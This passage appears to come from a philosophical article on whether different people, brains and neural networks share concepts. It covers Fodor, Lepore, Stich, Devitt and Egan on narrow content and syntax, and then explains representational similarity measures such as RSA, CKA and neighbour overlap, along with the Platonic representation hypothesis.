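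A theorist might accept the circle and compare all of Ana's states with all of Tom's at once. She would look for the pairing that best preserves the relations among the states, without assuming in advance that Ana and Tom share any particular belief. But one pattern may fit another in more than one way. We can lay one square on another in eight ways, counting those in which we turn it over, and we cannot tell from the shapes alone which corner corresponds to which. The theorist needs something outside the pattern to choose between equally good pairings.

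Another proposal is that only some beliefs or inferences fix a concept's content. Anyone with the concept of a bachelor, for example, may have to accept that bachelors are unmarried. This proposal requires a distinction between *analytic* truths, which hold because of what words or concepts mean, and *synthetic* truths, which also depend on how the world is. Fodor and Lepore reject this distinction. People can give up even a belief that seems central to a concept and still be thinking about the same thing. Those who thought that whales were fish were surely mistaken about whales rather than thinking of some other animal.

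Privileged inferences, if there are any, also connect a concept to other concepts, whose contents we must then identify. For example, the inference from *bachelor* to *unmarried* can help identify *bachelor* only if we know what makes two people's concepts of being unmarried the same. Eventually we reach concepts that we have to identify in some other way.

Reference offers an obvious way to stop the regress. On this approach, Ana and Tom share a belief if they attribute the same property to the same things, whatever else they believe. We can then measure how similar their views of whales are by counting the beliefs they share. But this requires an account of reference, and philosophers do not agree on one. A minimal theory also cannot use this approach.

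Gifford gives a case in which a generalisation seems to depend on shared reference. MacNell and colleagues reported in 2015 that students gave an online course worse ratings when the instructor had a feminine name, although nothing else about the course differed. Gifford argues that if each student's concept of a woman had a slightly different content, there would be as many biases as contents, rather than a single bias against women. The students' inner symbols may still differ in form, provided that they are all about women.

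### Counterparts in place of shared concepts

Gifford uses this difference between content and form to argue that people need not share *concepts* at all, where a concept is an inner symbol with both content and formal features. For his main example, he assumes that "torosaurus" and "triceratops" name the same kind of dinosaur. A boy who knows this has one concept, T, which he expresses with either word. His uncle does not know it and has a separate concept for each word.

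The boy asks to go to the museum with the torosaurus skull, and his uncle takes him to the right one. If communication required a shared concept, the boy's concept T would have to be the uncle's TOROSAURUS. Later the uncle picks up a book called *The Mighty Triceratops* and asks whether the boy has read it today. The boy answers that he has read all and only his books about triceratops, and his uncle understands that he has read this one. By the same reasoning, T would have to be the uncle's TRICERATOPS. But then the uncle's two concepts would be the same, and the case describes them as different.

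Shared reference between the speaker's and listener's concepts is not enough to explain why some conversations succeed and others fail. Suppose the boy answers instead that he has read all and only his books about *torosaurus*. His uncle concludes that he has not read *The Mighty Triceratops* and hands it to him. This conversation fails where the earlier one succeeded, even though all their concepts of the dinosaur still refer to the same kind of animal.

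Gifford replaces shared concepts with *counterpart* concepts, borrowing an idea from the philosopher David Lewis, who used counterparts to compare individuals in different possible worlds. Two concepts are counterparts in a conversation if and only if:

- they refer to the same thing, and
- for each belief that matters to the conversation, one concept occurs in a belief with that content if and only if the other occurs in the same role in a belief with that content.

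When the uncle asks about the book, the belief that matters is that the book is about triceratops. The boy's belief contains T and the uncle's contains TRICERATOPS, so these two concepts are counterparts. The uncle's TOROSAURUS is not a counterpart of T in that conversation, because none of his beliefs about the book's subject contain it. For the request about the museum, no such background belief matters, and shared reference is enough.

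The contradiction disappears because the counterpart relation depends on the conversation. T can be a counterpart of TOROSAURUS in one conversation and of TRICERATOPS in another, without the uncle's two concepts being the same. Within a single conversation, the relation seems to be transitive, unlike similarity above a threshold. The relation does not let a psychologist sort everyone's concepts into types, but Gifford thinks the psychologist can still state her generalisations in terms of content.

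A holist cannot use this solution. To decide whether the boy and his uncle have counterpart concepts, we must first know that both believe the book is about triceratops. Gifford says he identifies beliefs by their propositional content alone, to avoid a problem about when two people have the same belief. His proposal therefore lets people communicate without sharing concepts, but they must still share contents.

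### Positions in activation space

Churchland's approach, *state-space semantics*, seems to need no list of shared beliefs. It draws on artificial neural networks, in which simple units are joined by connections of different strengths. Each unit has a level of activation. In a basic network, activation passes from input units through a *hidden layer* to output units. If the hidden layer has three units, their activation levels at any moment are the coordinates of a point in a three-dimensional space. Churchland identifies a representation's content with its position in such a space, so that similar contents are close together.

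Fodor and Lepore discuss Churchland's example of a space for faces. It has three dimensions in the diagram, though Churchland thinks a realistic one would have at least twenty. Each dimension corresponds to a property such as nose width, and faces that look alike lie near one another. This depends on choosing the right dimensions. If we replaced nose width with the weight of the face's owner, the distances would no longer predict which faces look alike.

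In 1992 Fodor and Lepore asked what makes two people's spaces the same space. The spaces must at least have the same dimensions, and since the dimensions stand for properties, we must know when two dimensions have the same meaning. They called this "just the old semantic identity problem back again", in a passage that Laakso and Cottrell quote. In 1999 they divided it into three questions:

- *What determines which properties are dimensions?* We could locate apples in a space of colours, since typical apples are red. We could equally locate red in a space of fruits.
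- *What gives a dimension its own meaning?* If it is the dimension's position in some further space, we have a regress. If it is a causal link with the property, we can ask why a symbol for dogs should not get its meaning from a causal link with dogs, in which case positions in the space would be unnecessary.
- *How do we compare spaces with different dimensions?* One person thinks that Nebraska is about a thousand miles from Guadalajara, and another has never heard of Guadalajara. The first person's space has a dimension that the other's lacks, and nothing in the theory tells us how much this affects the similarity of their concepts of Nebraska.

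People may also give the same dimension different weights. Suppose two people both consider how well read someone is, but one thinks it matters only for judging philosophers and the other only for judging engineers. There is no obvious way to calculate how similar their concepts are.

### Comparing distances instead of dimensions

Laakso and Cottrell proposed comparing the distances between points to avoid the question of dimensions. On their proposal, two networks represent a set of things in the same way if things that are close together in one network are also close together in the other. In the table's invented example, one network has two hidden units and the other has three.

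| | Network X | Network Y |
|---|---|---|
| Position of red | (0, 0) | (0.1, 0.1, 0.1) |
| Position of yellow | (0.3, 0) | (0.1, 0.1, 0.7) |
| Position of blue | (0.3, 0.4) | (0.1, 0.9, 0.7) |
| Distance from red to yellow | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Distance from yellow to blue | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Distance from red to blue | 0.5 | 1.0 |

The positions have nothing obvious in common, but each distance in Y is twice the corresponding distance in X, so the two lists of distances have a correlation of 1, the highest possible. Moving, rotating, reflecting or uniformly enlarging the whole arrangement of points in a network would not change this correlation. For m stimuli there are m(m − 1)/2 distances to compare.

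Laakso and Cottrell tested the method on networks that sorted colour samples into red, yellow, green, blue and purple. Each of the 627 samples came with measurements of light at different wavelengths. They encoded the samples in four ways, which they compared to the sensory systems of different species. The "real" encoding used twelve numbers between 0 and 1. The "binary" encoding turned each of these numbers into eight binary digits, and the "Gaussian" encoding spread each over five units. The "sequential" encoding used only the sample's place in a list from 001 to 627. Because the list was ordered by colour, this number still carried some information about the sample's category.

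In the first experiment, every network had three hidden units, and five networks learned each encoding from different random starting strengths. The second experiment used only the real and sequential encodings, with minor changes, and varied the number of hidden units from one to ten. Networks with one or two hidden units failed to learn the task.

| Hidden layers compared | Correlation of distances |
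|---|---|
| Same encoding, different starting strengths (first experiment) | above 0.87 |
| Real, binary and Gaussian encodings with one another (first experiment) | above 0.8 |
| Same encoding, different numbers of hidden units from three to ten (second experiment) | 0.934 on average |
| Real with sequential encoding (second experiment) | about 0.3 |

The results provide good evidence that the number of units need not matter, but weaker evidence that the senses need not matter. The real and Gaussian inputs had almost the same pattern of distances before any learning, and the binary inputs had a correlation of about 0.6 with both. The sequential inputs were the hardest test because they were almost unrelated to the others. In the first experiment, learning brought the sequential networks much closer to the rest, though their correlations were still somewhat lower. In the second, their correlation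 with the rest was only about 0.3, which Laakso and Cottrell attribute mainly to shorter training. The networks also had to learn the same five categories, so we should expect some likeness between their hidden layers.

Laakso and Cottrell called their measure a robust criterion of content similarity, "of just the sort that Fodor and Lepore demanded". They published a longer account in 2000. Researchers have since developed the approach in many directions. Townsend (2023) extends it to compare networks with a wider range of settings. The Transmitter's *Mind over metrics* argues that there are now far too many competing measures.

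The method does depend on one kind of identity. To compare distances, we must know which point in one network corresponds to which point in the other, and Laakso and Cottrell pair the points produced by the same colour sample. Because the encodings differ, paired points can come from different inputs, but both trace back to the same coloured sample outside the networks. This fits well with the view that shared reference stops the regress, but less well with a minimal theory.

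A threshold for correlations also has the same defect as a threshold for shared beliefs. If X and Y have a correlation r, and Y and Z have a correlation s, then the correlation between X and Z can be as low as:

rs − √(1 − r²) × √(1 − s²)

When r and s are both 0.8, this is 0.64 − 0.36 = 0.28. So two networks could each match a third well without matching each other well.

### Fodor and Lepore's rejoinder

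Churchland welcomed the colour networks in 1998 as a "decisive answer" to Fodor and Lepore. Fodor and Lepore replied that he had answered a different question. Each dimension of a *neural* space is the activity of a neuron or unit, while each dimension of a *semantic* space is a property that things can have. Laakso and Cottrell showed how to compare neural spaces with different numbers of units, but Fodor and Lepore had asked how people with different beliefs can have similar concepts.

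They add that we cannot infer similar contents from similar neural states without a further argument. Physicalism, the view that mental states are physical states, does not supply one. It may imply that two people in exactly the same kind of brain state are in the same mental state, but it implies nothing about brain states that merely occupy corresponding positions in brains of different sizes. Even the function of a brain state may change, since a group of neurons that triggers flight in a small brain might not do so once connected to a larger one.

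Their main counterexample compares two people's concepts of a rock. Suppose that the first person's semantic space has only three dimensions, from hard to soft, from black to white and from heavy to light. The second person's space has the same three plus a fourth for how animate things are. The second person agrees with the first about how hard, dark and heavy rocks are, but thinks that rocks are more animate than turtles. The first person's whole space fits inside the second's, and rocks have the same position in the three shared dimensions. Yet we would hesitate to say that the two people have similar concepts of a rock.

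This is a good objection to a test that compares only the shared part of two spaces, which is the test Fodor and Lepore take a passage of Churchland's to propose. It is less effective against a test that compares all the distances. If she thinks rocks are more animate than turtles, then rocks will probably be closer to animals in her space than in his, and the correlation will fall. We would still need to decide how far it must fall before the concepts count as different.

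Another example is a direct objection to comparing distances. The supplement to *Some pitfalls of measuring representational similarity using representational similarity analysis* describes two hypothetical people. One represents dogs as small in size and medium in speed, and the other represents them as low in usefulness and medium in furriness. Dogs could occupy the same position in both spaces. If the same were true of other animals, all the distances would match, even though the two people represent dogs differently. Laakso and Cottrell could reply that matching points at least represent the same animal. But this reply again relies on what the points refer to, and it leaves out the properties each person attributes to dogs.

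One response is to give distances a smaller role. The thesis *Empirical Lessons for Philosophical Theories of Mental Content* develops Churchland's approach with a new account of the syntax of such networks. On an account of this kind, we could use distances only to group nearby points, treating each group as a single vehicle. Some other theory would then determine what each vehicle represents. Two networks could therefore have vehicles with identical contents even if their groups were arranged differently. Because content would no longer depend on the overall geometry, this response gives up Churchland's claim that a representation's position fixes its content.

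### The same problem for syntax

Aydede argues that Stich's syntactic theory faces the same problem, even though it does not use content at all. In his view, it has exactly the same structure as a functionalist theory of narrow content. Both identify a state by its causal role and then label it, the functionalist with a content and Stich with a formula.

Suppose Ana and Tom both have states that map to (p → q), p and q, and both draw the expected conclusion. But Ana's q-state also makes her look for an umbrella, while Tom's never would, whatever else he believed. Whether their q-states are of the same syntactic type depends on which interactions count. If every potential interaction counts, they are not, and hardly any two people will share a type. If only some count, Stich needs a principle for choosing them, just as Block does. If he settles for similar roles, his types will have the same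 problem as the concepts of Ana, Tom and Priya.

Aydede finds it odd that Fodor and Stich draw opposite lessons from this problem. Fodor thinks we cannot use causal roles to identify contents across people without ending up with holism, so he turns to reference. Stich thinks content is itself too holistic for science, so he turns to causal roles. If Fodor is right, causal roles should be no more useful for identifying syntactic types. If we can use them to identify syntactic types, as Stich thinks, it is unclear why we could not also use them to identify narrow contents.

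Stich can reply that scientific laws often involve idealisation. A psychologist could choose the mapping that best predicts what Ana and Tom do, and ignore small differences between them. This is reasonable, but a defender of narrow content can do the same. Stich's appeal to *potential* interactions does not distinguish the two theories either, because people also differ in what they would infer, notice and do. Defenders of both theories must decide which of those differences to ignore.

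## Which kind of sameness psychology needs

Scientists usually decide which differences to ignore by looking for laws. A chemist ignores the shapes of two lumps of gold because the lumps react alike whatever their shape. Psychologists could likewise group mental states in whichever way lets them state the most general and accurate laws about what people think and do.

Two versions of the representational theory of mind disagree about why psychological laws apply to mental states. On the *strong* version, the laws apply to states because of their content. On the *weak* version, the states have content, but the laws apply to them because of their form. For example, one law covers Mary and a stranger who both go to the refrigerator for orange juice. On the strong version, it covers them because they want and believe the same things. On the weak version, it covers them because their inner symbols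 are of the same syntactic types, and it would still cover them if the symbols were about something else. Stich's syntactic theory goes further and does not require the states to have any content.

### Fodor's two levels

Fodor appears to accept both versions, since he wants laws about content but mechanisms that respond only to form. He uses an analogy, which Devitt quotes, to show how the laws and mechanisms can belong to different levels. It is more or less a law that tall parents have tall children. Genes explain why the law holds, and we can describe how they work without mentioning anyone's height.

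In an unpublished paper, Fodor adds that one law about content may cover states with very different syntax, because different computations can have similar psychological effects. For example, Ana might work out 12 times 15 by adding 120 and 60, while Tom multiplies 6 by 30. Both come to believe the answer is 180. A psychologist who grouped their states only by syntax might miss what they have in common.

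Devitt thinks appeals to levels can be too easy, since people could use them to protect any discredited theory from its successor. He requires that the theory at each level explain something the other does not, and that the higher-level properties depend on the lower-level ones in the right way. He argues that Fodor's proposal meets these requirements at most for reasoning, and not for perception or action.

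### Perception, reasoning and action

Devitt divides mental processes into three kinds. The examples in the table are simplified.

| Process | Example | What we need to state the law, according to Devitt |
|---|---|---|
| From sensory input to thought | The sight of an echidna leads to a thought about an echidna | Meaning |
| From thought to thought | The thoughts that if it rains the match is off, and that it is raining, lead to the thought that the match is off | Syntax |
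| From thought to behaviour | The thought that Maggie is across the road, and a desire to greet her, lead to a wave | Meaning |

Devitt calls a property of a representation syntactic only if it depends solely on how the representation relates to other representations. Being a conditional is such a property. We can therefore state a law that people who believe a conditional and its "if" clause tend to infer its "then" clause, whatever the conditional is about. Laws about bad reasoning can be formal in the same way. People are poor at inferring from "if it rains, the match is off" and "the match is not off" that it is not raining, so there may be a law that they tend not to make inferences of this form.

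The comparison with computers supports a syntactic account of reasoning, but Devitt denies that it supports one of perception. Echidnas are not symbols, so relations among a person's symbols cannot explain why the sight of an echidna triggers one symbol and the sight of a platypus another. To state a law that explains this, we have to mention the first symbol's links with echidna-like stimuli, and Devitt counts those links as part of its meaning. This meaning is narrow and based on functional role, much like Block's. Devitt thinks the autonomy argument is basically right that psychology can do without truth conditions, but points out that it gives no reason to exclude every kind of meaning.

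Fodor might describe the inputs and outputs physically, so that a pattern of light causes a symbol to occur and another symbol makes a muscle contract. Devitt suspects that Fodor intends this, but objects that such laws connect psychology with physics and so do not make up a separate psychological level. He also argues that syntax cannot implement the meaning of a name like "Maggie". On Fodor's own account, that meaning depends on the name's relation to something that is not a symbol, namely Maggie or, on Twin Earth, Twin Maggie.

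This last argument refutes the claim that syntax *alone* implements content. Fodor could give up that claim and keep most of his theory. A person's height depends on diet as well as genes, yet we can still describe how genes work without mentioning height. Similarly, content could depend partly on the outside world even if only the form of a symbol affects what happens next in the head.

### Skinny and fat syntax

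Stich can answer the objection about perception by appealing to fat syntax, which takes account of a state's links with stimuli and behaviour. He contrasts it with a skinny standard, which requires only that two states interact with other inner states in much the same way. On the fat standard, a symbol triggered by echidnas differs in type from one triggered by platypuses. Stich says he always meant fat syntax, though he admits his writing was sometimes unclear.

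Devitt objects that if syntax includes links with stimuli and behaviour, Stich's theory is a theory of narrow meaning under another name, and only its holism is still radical. He compares Stich to a vegetable grower who claims to use only natural fertilisers, then explains that he meant natural fertilisers or any artificial ones needed to keep the vegetables alive.

This seems right about laws, as Aydede's comparison of the two theories suggests. The remaining disagreement is about whether matching in this way makes two states represent the world in the same way.

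### What narrow content leaves out

Stich thinks that Fodor's narrow content groups mental states very differently from fat syntax. The table compares three ways of grouping them. For narrow content, it uses Stich's bracketed vocabulary, on which two people who share a wide content also share a narrow one.

| People compared | Same wide content? | Same narrow content? | Same fat syntax? |
|---|---|---|---|
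| Oscar and Twin Oscar, each thinking about what he calls "water" | No | Yes | Yes |
| Helen Keller and a sighted person, each told that there is a fat cat in the room | Yes | Yes | No |
| A good reasoner and a poor one, each believing the same conditional | Yes | Yes | No |

The states in the second row have different links with sights and sounds. In the third row, the two people draw different conclusions from the same belief, so their states differ even on the skinny standard. Stich assumes, as Fodor does, that mental processes respond only to syntax. If so, states that differ in syntax will often have different causes and effects, and a psychologist who groups them by narrow content can't state many of the laws that describe them. Her groupings will also be vague in the way ordinary belief reports are, because Stich's brackets start from the wide contents that people ordinarily attribute.

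Kenneth Taylor defended Fodor by returning to Fodor's official definition of narrow content as a function. On that definition, Keller's thought and the sighted person's might differ in narrow content after all. Stich worries that hardly any two people would then share a narrow content. He also replies that nobody has given a reason to expect this definition to group mental states the same way fat syntax does.

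Stich's argument works against Fodor, but much less well against Block, whose conceptual roles can be as finely divided as fat syntactic types. A simpler response is that a psychologist can restrict a law to certain people instead of dividing up their beliefs. She might say that people with normal sight who face a cat in good light tend to believe that there is a cat in front of them. This law is about content, and Keller is not an exception to it because it covers only people with normal sight.

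### What syntax leaves out

The philosopher Frances Egan objects that Stich's claims for his theory are unfounded. In her view, content-based theories can state the generalisations that he thinks only syntax can capture, and they readily explain a large class of regularities in behaviour that a syntactic theory seems unable to explain.

Suppose that Keller and a sighted guest are each told that their building is on fire, and both leave. If we group their beliefs by content, one law covers them both, namely that people who believe their building is on fire and want to live tend to leave. If we group the beliefs by fat syntax, we need one law for Keller and another for the guest, and probably more for people with other differences in perception. We would then have to explain why all these laws predict the same thing. The movements that Keller and the guest make in leaving may also have little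 in common, as with Crane's greetings.

Stich could loosen his standard and count only the interactions that matter to leaving the building. But he would need a reason to ignore the rest, and the obvious reason is that both people believe there is a fire. The better grouping seems to depend on what we are explaining. A theory of how people recognise cats has to treat Keller and the sighted person differently, whereas a theory of what people do once they believe something can often treat them alike.

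### Burge and Marr's theory of vision

Philosophers have also tested these views on a working scientific theory, David Marr's account of early vision, which he set out in his 1982 book *Vision*. One part of it concerns a filter that takes in the light intensity at each point of the image on the retina and calculates how the intensity changes across the image. In Marr's mathematical description, it computes:

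∇²(G ∗ I)

Here I is the array of intensities, G is a bell-shaped function used to smooth it, ∗ stands for the smoothing operation, and ∇² measures how the rate of change is itself changing. To see how this helps to find edges, take a single row of intensities and ignore the smoothing:

- The intensities are 2, 2, 2, 8, 8, 8.
- The differences between neighbours are 0, 0, 6, 0, 0.
- The differences between those are 0, 6, −6, 0.

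The change of sign between 6 and −6, called a *zero-crossing*, marks the sudden jump in brightness. Such jumps often occur at the edges of objects.

Burge claimed in 1986 that Marr's theory classifies visual states by wide content. Externalists commonly support such claims by pointing to what psychologists want to explain. The visual system's task is to find the shapes and positions of things around the animal, so whether it succeeds depends on the animal's surroundings as well as its brain. If Burge is right, a respected theory of vision violates the principle of psychological autonomy.

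The linguist Noam Chomsky thinks that Burge confused Marr's theory with its informal presentation. On his view, it is meaningless to ask whether a frog's visual state represents a fly or a moving dot, and saying that a structure "represents an edge" is just a convenient way of classifying it by its role in processing.

### Egan's two kinds of content

Egan's position lies between Burge's and Chomsky's. Her *In Defence of Narrow Mindedness* (1999) argues that two mechanisms are computationally the same if they compute the same mathematical function with the same algorithm. Marr's filter would still compute its function on a planet where light behaved differently. Its states may represent edges here, but they would be the same computational states if they represented something else or nothing at all. Egan concludes that computational psychology does not need narrow content. Philosophers thought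 it did because they assumed that computational states have their contents essentially.

In the later *How to Think about Mental Content*, Egan distinguishes two kinds of content. The *mathematical content* of a mechanism's inputs and outputs consists of the arguments and values of the function it computes. *Cognitive content* concerns the things that matter to a particular task, such as edges in vision. Egan treats mathematical content as part of the theory and cognitive content as part of an *intentional gloss*, a commentary that connects the mathematics to the ability we want to explain.

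Her other example is a theory of reaching by Shadmehr and Wise (2005). To guide a hand to a cup, the brain works out where the hand is, subtracts its position from the cup's, and converts the result into changes in the angles of the joints. If the hand is at (10, 5) and the cup is at (40, 25), the subtraction is:

(40, 25) − (10, 5) = (30, 20)

Egan points out that a sailor could use the same calculation to find a course to buried treasure, given the positions of the treasure and the ship relative to her home port. The mathematical content is the same in both cases, and cups and treasure appear only in the gloss.

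Christopher Peacocke questions whether a theory of this kind can explain intentional states, such as seeing that a surface is near. He argues that a theory describing only non-semantic properties can explain only non-semantic properties. Egan answers that the interpretation connects these properties to intentional states. In our surroundings, certain states of the visual system vary with the depth of surfaces, so the system allows us to see depth by computing its usual function. The same states might also happen to vary with the stock market, but that would not matter to a theory of vision.

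Egan also adapts a thought experiment of Segal's to argue that the natural facts don't determine which cognitive content is correct. A visual mechanism called Visua has states that vary with the edges of objects on Earth. Twin Visua is a physical duplicate on a planet where light behaves differently, and its states vary with shadows, which help its owner see where things are. To describe both mechanisms in the same way, a textbook author could invent the word "edgedow", which covers edges and shadows, and say that both represent edgedows. In Egan's story, the textbook then sells less well on Earth, because readers there want to know how they see edges. On her view, "edge" and "edgedow" are equally respectable scientifically, and the choice between them depends on what the audience wants explained.

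On her account, Visua and Twin Visua share a cognitive content under the interplanetary description but not under the local ones, although the mechanisms are the same throughout. The account is therefore a minimal theory for the purposes of computational psychology. It resembles the weak representational theory, except that the states have their mathematical content essentially, and their other contents depend partly on the theorist's interests.

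Burge could point out that Egan's explanation of sight still depends on the surroundings. Her theory includes some facts about the surroundings, for example that sharp changes in brightness at several scales often correspond to the boundaries of objects. But this does not require her to classify the *states* by their surroundings, just as we can classify keys by their shapes even though we have to mention the lock to explain why a key opens a door.

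The role of theorists' interests in Egan's account is more questionable. In dim light, a shadow may trigger the state that normally tracks edges. On her view, the mechanism is computing its usual function, and its state is mistaken only relative to the task we are trying to explain. Shea would reply that selection or learning can give a mechanism its task, regardless of what we want to explain. It is also unclear how far Egan's account extends beyond perception and movement. Marr could describe his filter by the function it computes, but nobody knows what function a detective computes when he decides that the butler is lying. Until someone finds out, we cannot replace the content of the detective's beliefs with a mathematical description.

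### Fodor's conditions for vindicating belief

Fodor wants to save everyday psychology, and wrote that its collapse would be "the greatest intellectual catastrophe in the history of our species". But he does not think that all of it is true. In *Psychosemantics* he proposed that a scientific theory supports the existence of beliefs and desires if it posits states that meet three conditions:

1. They are semantically evaluable, as a belief is when we can call it true or false.
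2. They have causal powers.
3. The generalisations that people implicitly rely on in everyday psychology are largely true of them.

Stich sides against Fodor on two of the three conditions. He grants that computational states have causal powers, but he thinks they fail the third condition because laws about syntax do not match laws about narrow content. He also doubts that they meet the first, since whether we credit a state with a given content depends on the context in which someone asks.

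The score seems premature. Even if one detailed law covers Keller and another covers sighted people, it can still be true that people who believe a building is on fire tend to leave, and Fodor asks only that such generalisations be *largely* true. On the first condition, Aydede's distinction between beliefs and reports of beliefs allows beliefs to have definite truth conditions even if our reports of them vary.

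### Ramsey, Stich and Garon on distributed networks

Another argument against beliefs concerns how the brain stores them. William Ramsey, Stich and Joseph Garon published it in 1990, and Stich restates it in *Do True Believers Exist?* and answers a reply by the philosopher Andy Clark. It starts from the claim that everyday psychology treats beliefs as functionally discrete, meaningful states that help to cause other beliefs and behaviour. Ramsey, Stich and Garon call this *propositional modularity*. It implies that we can usually expect a definite answer when we ask whether a particular belief played a part in a particular inference.

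Their example is Inspector Clouseau. The butler says he spent the night at the village hotel and came back on the morning train. Clouseau believes that the hotel is closed for the season and that the morning train is out of service, and he concludes that the butler is lying. According to common sense, he may have relied on either belief or both.

In some neural networks, however, the same connections store many pieces of information at once. Ramsey, Stich and Garon argue that we then cannot say which piece led to a given conclusion. If human memory works like this, it does not contain beliefs as everyday psychology describes them. Many tests of sameness would also have nothing to apply to. Ana's and Tom's networks might both correctly answer that water is wet, although neither contained a separate vehicle for that belief. Stich acknowledges that such networks are awkward for his own syntactic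 theory as well as for Fodor.

Clark replied that we can identify a belief as a cause without locating it in the network, by asking whether the person would have acted the same way without it. Suppose Stich sees a car crash and telephones for help. He would not have called if he had not believed there had been a crash, but he would still have called if he had not believed that cats have fur. So the first belief caused the call and the second did not.

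Stich objects that Clark's test fails when a person has more than one good reason for a conclusion. Suppose that only the belief about the train actually led Clouseau to his conclusion. Without it, he might have remembered that the hotel was closed and reached the same conclusion. The test would then wrongly imply that the belief about the train played no part.

This is a good objection to the test, but it does not rescue the original argument. If two boys throw stones at a window and the first stone breaks it, the window might have broken even if the first boy had stayed at home, but his stone still caused the break. Clark needs a better test for causes, as does everyone else who tries to define them by what would have happened otherwise. A closer study of a network might still show which information it used on a particular occasion.

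### Stich's later doubts

By the time he answered Clark, Stich had come to doubt that such arguments could show that there are no beliefs. He separates two eliminativist claims. The weaker is that beliefs and desires will have no place in a mature science of behaviour. The stronger is that they do not exist, just as there is no phlogiston, the substance chemists once thought burning things gave off. Even if everyday psychology is badly mistaken about beliefs, the stronger claim does not follow without an account of what the word "belief" refers to.

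On a simple *description theory*, a term refers to whatever fits nearly all the claims of the theory containing it. Any substantial error in our theory of belief would then show that beliefs do not exist. But most current scientific theories probably contain errors too, so we might have to deny the existence of nearly everything they describe. On the *causal-historical theory* that William Lycan prefers, "belief" picks out a natural kind that people may have badly misunderstood. It is then hard to see how any discovery could show that there are no beliefs. By similar reasoning, we might even say that phlogiston exists and is really oxygen.

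In 1990, Ramsey, Stich and Garon suggested that the right theory of reference must lie somewhere between these two. Stich later decided that there was no right theory for such cases. Philosophers test theories of reference against people's intuitions, which presumably come from an unstated theory that people already use. To show how little this unstated theory covers, Stich asks readers to imagine that the claims of a scientific theory they accept turn out to be false one after another, and to judge at each step whether its central term still refers to anything. In his experience, most people who try this no longer have clear intuitions once the scientific theory is seriously mistaken.

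He concludes that if everyday psychology is as mistaken as eliminativists think, the claim that there are no beliefs is probably neither true nor false. He admits that he lacks the data to defend this persuasively. He also argues that a definite answer would not matter much. Reference is one of many possible relations between words and things, and he thinks it stands out only because our intuitions favour it. Under some other relation, "believes that water is wet" would apply to many people.

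These doubts also weaken one use of the autonomy argument. Stich had once argued that the states psychology needs are not beliefs, because beliefs depend on a person's surroundings and those states do not. Stich now points out that this shows only that two theories make incompatible claims about the states they describe. The theories could still be describing the same states, just as the two chemists who disagree about whether water is an element are both talking about water.

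He also argues that there may be no single correct notion of mental representation. He agrees with Robert Cummins that we should look at what a given scientific theory uses representations to explain, and then ask what representations must be like to do that. The answer for theories that treat the mind as a computer may differ from the answers for neuroscience or neural networks, and Stich sees no reason to expect one of these approaches to replace the others. If he is right, researchers in different fields can use different standards for when two states represent the same thing, as long as they don't draw conclusions from one standard that only another would support.

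## What matching geometry shows in brains and AI models

Researchers who compare brains or neural networks usually adopt a measurable standard. They give two systems the same items, as Laakso and Cottrell did with their colour networks, and compare the pattern of distances between one system's responses with the pattern in the other. This pattern is called a system's *representational geometry*. The method lets researchers compare a person with a monkey or a computer. It is now common in neuroscience and in AI research, where some people take the results as evidence that very different systems are coming to represent the world in the same way.

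### Comparing tables of distances

Neuroscientists call this method *representational similarity analysis*, or RSA. Suppose we show Ana pictures of a cat, a dog, a van and a bus while we record activity in part of her visual system. Each picture produces a pattern of activity, and we measure how much each pair of patterns differs, which gives six distances. We then give the same pictures to an artificial network and calculate the six distances between its patterns. The figures in the table are invented.

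| Pair | Distance in Ana | Rank | Distance in the network | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat and dog | 2.0 | 1 | 3.0 | 2 |
| cat and van | 6.0 | 3 | 4.0 | 3 |
| cat and bus | 8.5 | 6 | 5.1 | 5 |
| dog and van | 6.3 | 4 | 5.0 | 4 |
| dog and bus | 8.1 | 5 | 5.4 | 6 |
| van and bus | 3.6 | 2 | 1.4 | 1 |

The two sets of distances are in different units, so researchers often compare the ranks. If d is the difference between a pair's two ranks, and there are n pairs, the rank correlation is:

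1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)) = 1 − (6 × 4) / (6 × 35) ≈ 0.89

A score of 1 would mean that Ana and the network put the six pairs in exactly the same order. Real studies use far more items. A hundred pictures, for example, would give 4,950 distances.

We did not have to match any of Ana's neurons with a unit in the network, and neither system's responses had to look like the pictures. Nikolaus Kriegeskorte, Marieke Mur and Peter Bandettini make a related distinction in a 2008 article on RSA, quoted in The Brains Blog's *Anxiety about the internal*. A *first-order* isomorphism is a likeness between a representation and its object. Nobody can take this too literally, since "A chair does not fit into the human skull." A *second-order* isomorphism is a likeness between two sets of relations. For example, Ana's response to a chair may be closer to her response to a stool than to a giraffe, just as chairs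 are more like stools than like giraffes.

### Centred kernel alignment and shared neighbours

Studies of AI often use *linear centred kernel alignment*, or linear CKA, which Simon Kornblith and colleagues introduced in 2019. We first subtract a system's average response from each of its responses. For every two items i and j, we then multiply each unit's activity for i by its activity for j and add up the results. The sum is large when both items push the same units strongly in the same direction. If A and B are the resulting tables for two systems, the formula that Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, give for CKA comes to this:

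CKA(A, B) = Σ A<sub>ij</sub>B<sub>ij</sub> / (√Σ A<sub>ij</sub>² × √Σ B<sub>ij</sub>²)

Suppose each system has only one unit. For three items, the first system's unit has activity 1, 2 and 3, and the second's has activity 1, 1 and 4. Subtracting each unit's average gives −1, 0, 1 and −1, −1, 2. The sum in the numerator is 9 and the two square roots in the denominator are 2 and 6, so the CKA is 9/12, or 0.75.

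Like Laakso and Cottrell's correlation of distances, the linear CKA score stays the same if we move, rotate, reflect or evenly enlarge a system's whole arrangement of responses. The score can change if we stretch the arrangement in only one direction. It can also fall if we alter all the distances but keep their order, which would not affect a rank correlation.

A third measure, *neighbour overlap*, uses only each item's nearest neighbours. For each item, we find the k closest items in each system and calculate the fraction that the two systems share. The neighbour overlap is the average of these fractions. In the table above, with k = 1, the cat and the dog are each other's nearest neighbours in both systems, and so are the van and the bus. The overlap is therefore 1, the highest possible, although the rank correlation is only 0.89. Much of the recent dispute about AI models arises because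 two systems can agree perfectly by one measure and imperfectly by another.

### The Platonic representation hypothesis

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) used neighbour overlap to support the proposal that neural networks trained on different data, and for different purposes, are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name comes from Plato's story of prisoners in a cave who see only the shadows of things. Photographs and sentences are like the shadows, and the hypothesis is that a network trained on enough of either will recover the structure of the world that produced them.

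Huh and colleagues first compared 78 vision models and found that the more competent ones were more alike. They then compared vision models with language models, using captioned images from Wikipedia. They gave the images to the vision models and the captions to the language models, then checked whether images that were neighbours in a vision model had captions that were neighbours in a language model. Language models that were better at predicting text tended to match the vision models better.

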